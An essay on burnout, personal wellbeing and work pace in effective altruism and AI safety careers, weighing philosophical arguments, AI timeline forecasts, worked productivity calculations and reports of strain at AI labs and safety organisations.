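If happiness is defended only as a means to productivity, people who work well while miserable have no reason to pursue it, and others end up telling themselves that every holiday is an investment. Some effective altruists who have had severe burnout say that rest and friendship stopped giving them pleasure once they valued these things only for helping them work. Telling such people to enjoy music for its own sake because it will make them more productive doesn't quite solve the problem, since enjoying it that way requires accepting that they might do less good.

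Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) argues that people who can prevent something very bad ought to do so, unless it means giving up something of comparable moral importance. On the stronger version of his view, they should keep giving until giving more would hurt them as much as it would help the recipient. Unlike the young Wise, Singer counts the giver's happiness in its own right, but no more than anyone else's, so on his view saving many lives easily outweighs one person's unhappy career.

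In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf questions whether anyone should want to be as morally good as possible. Such a person would have little room for music, cooking, sport or anything else people value for reasons other than morality. Wolf argues that being morally better isn't always a better way to live, and that people can reasonably judge a life by other standards too. She doesn't conclude that morality requires less than philosophers think.

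Wise reached a similar position in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019). Improving the world is one of her goals, alongside being a good parent, spouse and friend. When she gives to a friend's fundraiser, she does it to support the friend and doesn't pretend it is a cost-effective way to help strangers. This works well for money, which people can divide between goals, as Todd does with his income. A career is harder to divide because most people have one job at a time, and it affects all their goals.

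Neyman tests how far people accept this with an imaginary button. Anyone who presses it will always take the action with the most impact for the rest of their life, even at great personal sacrifice. Many of the effective altruists he asked said they would press it. Neyman would not, because he values enjoying his life and career for their own sake. 80,000 Hours reports that most of its readers also treat making a difference as one important career goal among several.

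Thomas Woodside, commenting on Neyman's essay, argued that having several goals doesn't remove the conflict. Neyman had drawn impact and personal satisfaction on similar scales, so choosing a pleasant career meant giving up little impact. If a few careers account for most of the possible impact, as Woodside expects, the pleasant career might do a hundredth as much good as the most useful one. Nobody's happiest life is a hundred times better for them than their most useful one. Woodside concluded that people must either give their other goals extremely high weight or let impact guide every decision. He suggested that people keep Neyman's picture in mind most of the time, but remember the harsher one when they face a new career decision. Neyman replied that he does give his other goals that much weight in practice, though he wasn't comfortable defending it.

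The post *incorrectly overemphasizing effective careers* describes a related line of reasoning as a mistake, using the example of a person who bases a career choice almost half on family, almost half on happiness and 10% on impact. Suppose family and happiness get 45% each. A comfortable job that scores 1 on everything totals 1, while an important job that scores 0 on family and happiness but 100 on impact totals 10, so the important job wins. But if we rescale impact so that the important job scores 1 and the comfortable one 0.01, the comfortable job wins by about 0.9 to 0.1, although neither job has changed. The person was trying to avoid deciding how much unhappiness they would accept for a given amount of good, but the percentages can't settle the choice until they decide that.

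Berg argues that the effective altruism movement has been inconsistent about this question. Its members are strict about effectiveness, criticising people who give to anything but the best causes, but lax about altruism, where the usual standard is 10% of income, which even some of its supporters call arbitrary. They also disagree about whether doing good is a duty. In a 2017 survey, over 56% of members saw effective altruism more as a duty than as an opportunity, while 80% of leaders in a 2015 survey reportedly thought it should not include sacrifice, though Berg could not trace the leaders' survey. She concludes that, given its own commitments, the movement should demand more altruism rather than less effectiveness.

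Berg writes about donations and leaves open whether the same inconsistency affects careers. Advice that is strict about which problem to work on but relaxed about working hours seems similarly inconsistent. Her discussion of alienation makes such advice harder to defend. Parents often spend far more than 10% of their income on their children without feeling alienated, because they chose that project, whereas a much smaller donation to a cause someone doesn't care about can feel alienating. A person might also find 60 hours a week on a problem they love easier to live with than 40 on a problem they don't. If their happiness is a good enough reason to limit their hours, it is unclear why it isn't also a good enough reason to choose the problem they love.

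Other people lose less when someone works fewer hours than when that person moves to a much less important problem. Cutting a 60-hour week to 40 hours gives up at most a third of the work, if output rises no faster than hours, and Pencavel's results suggest that the loss is often smaller. Moving to a problem a tenth as important gives up 90% of the good, and moving to one a hundredth as important gives up 99%. Someone can value their happiness enough to justify losing a third, but not 90% or more. They also can't make up the difference with effort, since nobody can work ten times as many hours.

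If wellbeing counts in its own right, Bob no longer needs to exaggerate his risk of burnout. He can say he wants his weekends, but then he has to admit that other people may lose something as a result. The philosopher Theron Pummer, whose view Berg discusses, offers one way to limit what Bob owes them. Pummer imagines two runaway trolleys, one threatening a single person and the other a hundred, and someone who can stop only one of them, by losing an arm. Nobody has to give up an arm, but anyone willing to must save the hundred.

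For careers, this would mean nobody has to take a job that makes them miserable, but someone choosing between two equally bearable jobs must take the one that does more good. Berg doubts that such a rule can satisfy everyone. Many philosophers reject the assumption that people must do the most good unless they have a special excuse, while committed utilitarians would make fewer exceptions. The sacrifice in Pummer's example is also clearer than it usually is in a career. The donor knows they will lose an arm, but a person who turns down an important job may never learn how unhappy it would have made them.

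## What changes in AI safety work

Todd's argument for a sustainable pace assumes a 40-year career. Many people in AI safety doubt they have that long, because they expect AI to take over their work, or the outcome to be settled, well before they retire. How hard they should work therefore depends partly on AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

### How long the work will matter

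Forecasters disagree by decades about when highly capable AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

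The different milestones explain some of the gap, since an AI could do AI research without being able to do a judge's job. But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, about 20 years before the panel's median dates. The panel answered in April and May, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier. Someone planning a career can't rely on either forecast.

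In the worked example, the hard worker produces 25% more per year than the steady worker and burns out after three years. If the work matters for only two more years, the hard worker produces 2.5 units of good and the steady worker produces 2. This is the strongest case for a sprint, a deliberate, time-limited period at a pace nobody could keep up. The hard worker burns out only after the work has stopped mattering, but still has to live through the burnout.

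The totals for longer horizons look quite different, if burnout again halves output for good:

| Pace | Work matters for 2 years | For 5 years | For 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Hard, burns out after 3 years | 2.5 | 4.75 | 12.25 |
| Hard, burns out after 1 year | 1.75 | 3.25 | 10.75 |
| Hard for 2 years, then steady, never burns out | 2.5 | 5.5 | 20.5 |

Someone who intends to work hard until they break gains half a unit if the horizon is 2 years and loses 7.75 units if it is 20. If those are the only two possibilities, they need to be about 94% sure of the shorter one to break even. Someone who stops after two years gains half a unit either way, provided they stop before they break. Short timelines are therefore a reason for a sprint with a fixed end, but a poor reason to work at that pace indefinitely. However, someone who expects next year to be decisive may expect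 the same a year later and keep extending the sprint.

Even over two years, the hard worker comes out ahead only by lasting at least about 16 months before burning out. In the Swedish data, symptoms built up over roughly a year, so someone who is already strained when the sprint begins may not last 16 months.

The calculation also assumes that overwork doesn't damage judgement. If fatigue leads people to make decisions that reduce the value of their work by a fifth, the 25% gain disappears. That could easily happen in research or policy.

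### Urgency and judgement

In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Elias Schmied (2026) argues that this danger is greatest for people trying to improve the long-term future, because they can't be sure whether they are helping or doing harm. Bad regulation could make matters worse, and safety research could speed up AI progress. People concerned about AI safety contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People this unsure of their impact need to keep checking whether they are on the right course, but the harder they push towards a goal, the more they distort the evidence to justify it and the less room they have to step back. Schmied concludes that, all else being equal, they should try less hard.

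Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, Toner's former manager, who thinks the odds that his work does more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49. Suppose the possible good and harm are equally large. At 51%, a normal workload produces an expected 0.02 units of good, and working 25% more raises this to 0.025. If the strain lowers the probability to 50.8%, the gain disappears. For someone whose work is 90% likely to help, the probability would have to fall to 82% to cancel the gain from the same extra hours.

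Schmied supports the psychological claim only by calling it well known, and accepts that other arguments may outweigh it. One commenter pointed out that reflecting on whether one is on the right course is also a way of trying hard, so people could put more of their effort into it. Schmied doubts that consciously trying to be objective would undo the distortion. Another commenter suggested that a group can reason well even if its members are biased, as a court does with opposing lawyers. Schmied replied that nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future, so nothing forces a mistaken group to stop.

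Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, suggests deciding when to suspend normal life based on how much time there is and whether people know what to do. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may be right to skip sleep, while someone with a year should sleep as usual tonight. Working excessive hours at a mind-numbing job may make sense for someone who will otherwise lose their home, because they know that paying the mortgage will save it. People who don't know how to solve a problem do better to preserve their general abilities, including the energy to notice something new.

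Salamon thought people had a poor idea of how to make AI safe. She suspected that most people burning themselves out might contribute at least as much by building their general abilities, even over five years. Her argument relies more on the second principle than the first, so shorter timelines alone don't defeat it.

Salamon also has personal reasons for caution. Around 2016 she badly wanted to try to have a child, but decided that she probably shouldn't, given short timelines and her ability to help with AI safety. She talked it through with people she trusted and thought she had made peace with the decision, but ended up in what she calls "a sort of bleached out depression". Her story closely resembles Wise's. Ten years later, the work she thought so urgent is still unfinished. A commenter replied to her essay that many people need the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves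 and could take on much harder things without breaking.

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether people should focus on short timelines. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask where a person's efforts would do most good, setting aside how likely each date is. Earlier dates leave the problem more neglected and the risk of AI seizing control higher, while later dates give people time to learn, recruit and build organisations. They also estimate that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because power is less likely to be concentrated among very few people.

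By one estimate, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should focus on the 2027 timeline only if they could cit the risk by more than about 1.5 points there. According to the same analysis, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. Funders probably don't, and efforts to improve the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk do the most good if AI takes more than ten years. A student who needs two years of training can do little about the 2027 timeline however hard they work, so they should mostly plan for longer timelines, where a steady pace works better.

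### What is known about strain in the field

Accounts of extreme hours come mainly from AI companies. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026) summarises BBC interviews with a handful of current and former staff. Some described weeks-long pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic that took more than 90 hours a week. One former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. Both figures exceed the 63 hours a week at which output peaked in the factories Pencavel studied, though coding and research may differ. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains that sprints normally precede a launch but can turn into long-term overload at these companies. The BBC had no comparison group, and many of these people build products rather than work on safety.

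Several staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave or had counselling for psychological difficulties, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Lee Won-ji's *Are We Making a Monster?* (Electronic Times, South Korea, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter blamed intense testing before model releases and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading. Without knowing how many staff were affected, or how many take leave at similar institutions, we can't tell whether this is unusual.

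Greenberg's survey, which he discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that long hours are only part of the problem. The most common difficulty was switching off after work, which 68% of respondents reported. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Some said their anxiety fell once they began working in the field, so leaving it wouldn't necessarily calm them. Respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45, and not all worked on AI safety.

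*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) reports a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area where the author spent a summer. One resident burned out quickly and moved back towards a conventional career, and workload alone didn't seem to explain it. People there talk about AI over lunch, go home to housemates who work on AI, and meet the same crowd at parties. The author also heard complaints about senior colleagues who were excellent in a crisis but unreliable about ordinary things like setting clear expectations. These are one person's observations in an intense setting, with no comparison group, and the author plans interviews to check them.

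A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety describes similar patterns. One client had let the subject take over his identity, and felt lonely because nobody near him shared his interest. Another, a student, thought about AI safety all the time and didn't recognise the burnout that followed. The cases are disguised, and because they describe people in difficulty, they can't show how common such problems are.

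One writer in the effective altruism movement argues that burnout in AI safety usually comes from hopelessness, not overwork. They know many people who took weeks or months off and returned to the same problem. This claim is also based on the writer's acquaintances, and the survey doesn't support it as a general rule. Only 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression, while 59% reported burnout, so at least half of those with burnout didn't report feeling hopeless. But hopelessness is a good explanation when rest doesn't help.

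Insecure employment may affect wellbeing as much as fear of extinction does. Many newcomers move between fellowships that each last a few months. In a data set of 647 people who had completed AI safety fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. When MATS, a research training programme, followed up 18 people five months after their extended fellowships ended, a third were doing independent research and about 17% were unemployed.

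Early-career academics, who face similar insecurity, are the nearest thing to a comparison group. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health problems. In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The questions differ, but the similar figures suggest that much of the strain in AI safety has ordinary causes, which employers know how to address. They don't show that AI safety is a healthy place to work, since academia is notorious for poor mental health.

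### Choosing a role and setting its pace

A software engineer might have two job offers in AI safety. One is on a team that tests models before release, where companies' launch dates set the pace. The other is in policy research, with ordinary hours. The engineer expects to be equally good at both and thinks they matter equally. The testing job isn't necessarily worse, because it has well-defined tasks and real deadlines, which fit Salamon's principles. The engineer mainly needs to know how much time there is to recover between launches.

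The best people to ask are current team members and, if possible, someone who has left. The engineer could ask how many weekends they worked in the past three months, what happened after the last launch, and who decides which tasks to drop when there are too many. The engineer could also check how long the contract runs and what usually follows it. A few weeks' trial can show whether the engineer likes the tasks and the manager, but it is a poor test of whether they can sustain the work, since burnout takes much longer to develop. Someone moving to a new city for the job should also consider whether they will still have friends who don't work on AI.

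Over a short horizon, how soon a job would burn someone out matters more than how badly. One effective altruist, who works on programmes for young people entering the field, estimates that their output when burnt out is about 0.3 times normal, and sometimes below zero. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 in the worked example lowers the break-even horizon only from 4.5 years to about 4.1. Even zero output after burnout would lower it only to 3.75. But if output falls to 0.3 after one year instead of three, working hard produces more in total only when the horizon is shorter than about 16 months.

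A sprint makes most sense when a task is well understood and loses much of its value after a certain date, such as finishing the tests on a model before its launch or answering a government consultation before it closes. The possibility that AI might arrive next year is a weaker reason to sprint, because nobody can say when that sprint would end or what would complete it. Fear also suits short periods. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) writes that it evolved to prompt short bursts of drastic action, and that people can't work in that state for months or years.

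To follow Toner's advice to choose a sprint knowingly and tell other people, a person can agree an end date with their manager and partner before it starts, decide which other tasks to drop, and book time off for afterwards. They can also keep one day a week free, since the workers Pencavel studied gained nothing from giving up Sundays, and extend the sprint only if a colleague outside it agrees. If Schmied is right about judgement, they should also settle large questions, such as whether the project is worth doing, before the sprint or after resting.

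### Changing role or leaving the field

Even on short timelines, people with burnout can get more done by taking leave than by working through it, though some think they are obliged to keep working. Someone with two years left who works at 30% of their normal output would produce the equivalent of 0.6 years of normal work. If three months' leave restored them fully, they would produce 1.75 years' worth. In this example, leave increases their total output as long as full recovery takes less than about 17 months.

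If rest doesn't help, long hours probably aren't the cause, and the person needs to find out what is before choosing another job. Someone who feels hopeless about everything may be depressed and should see a doctor. Someone who feels hopeless only about their own project should ask whether it has a realistic chance of helping, and move to a better one if it doesn't. A bad manager or a poor fit is also a reason to change roles within AI safety before considering work on a different problem.

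Leaving makes sense when someone has recovered, tried another kind of role and become miserable again, or when they can see that no role they could realistically get would suit them. It can also make sense much earlier if their health is getting worse. Waiting can make it harder to return to an old career. One anonymous survey respondent said a high-impact career had left them unproductive and unhappy for years, but they carried on because many effective altruists they knew were also suffering and still working. When they tried to return to their old career with children, they could no longer do it as well, and the family support they had counted on was gone. Someone entering the field could reduce this risk by keeping some savings, staying in touch with former colleagues, and setting a date to review the decision while their old career is still open to them.

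### What employers can do

Managers control many of the causes that individuals can't fix. They can set clear priorities, leave time between sprints, and hire enough people that a project doesn't fail when one person is absent. Karnofsky's response when Toner was overloaded is a good model. Employers and funders could also offer longer contracts or pay people for the months between fellowships.

Counselling and peer support may help too, but the evidence is thin. One provider of group courses based on cognitive behavioural therapy estimates, from its own earlier groups of effective altruists, that the courses can add four to eight productive hours a week. Offering support doesn't ensure people use it. A coach who has worked with the community for nearly five years has had only about a dozen enquiries from it outside conferences, so managers may need to give people working time to use support.

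Funders find it easier to count new recruits than to notice who is still doing good work five years later. They could ask training programmes to report where former participants are working after two years, and why some have left the field.
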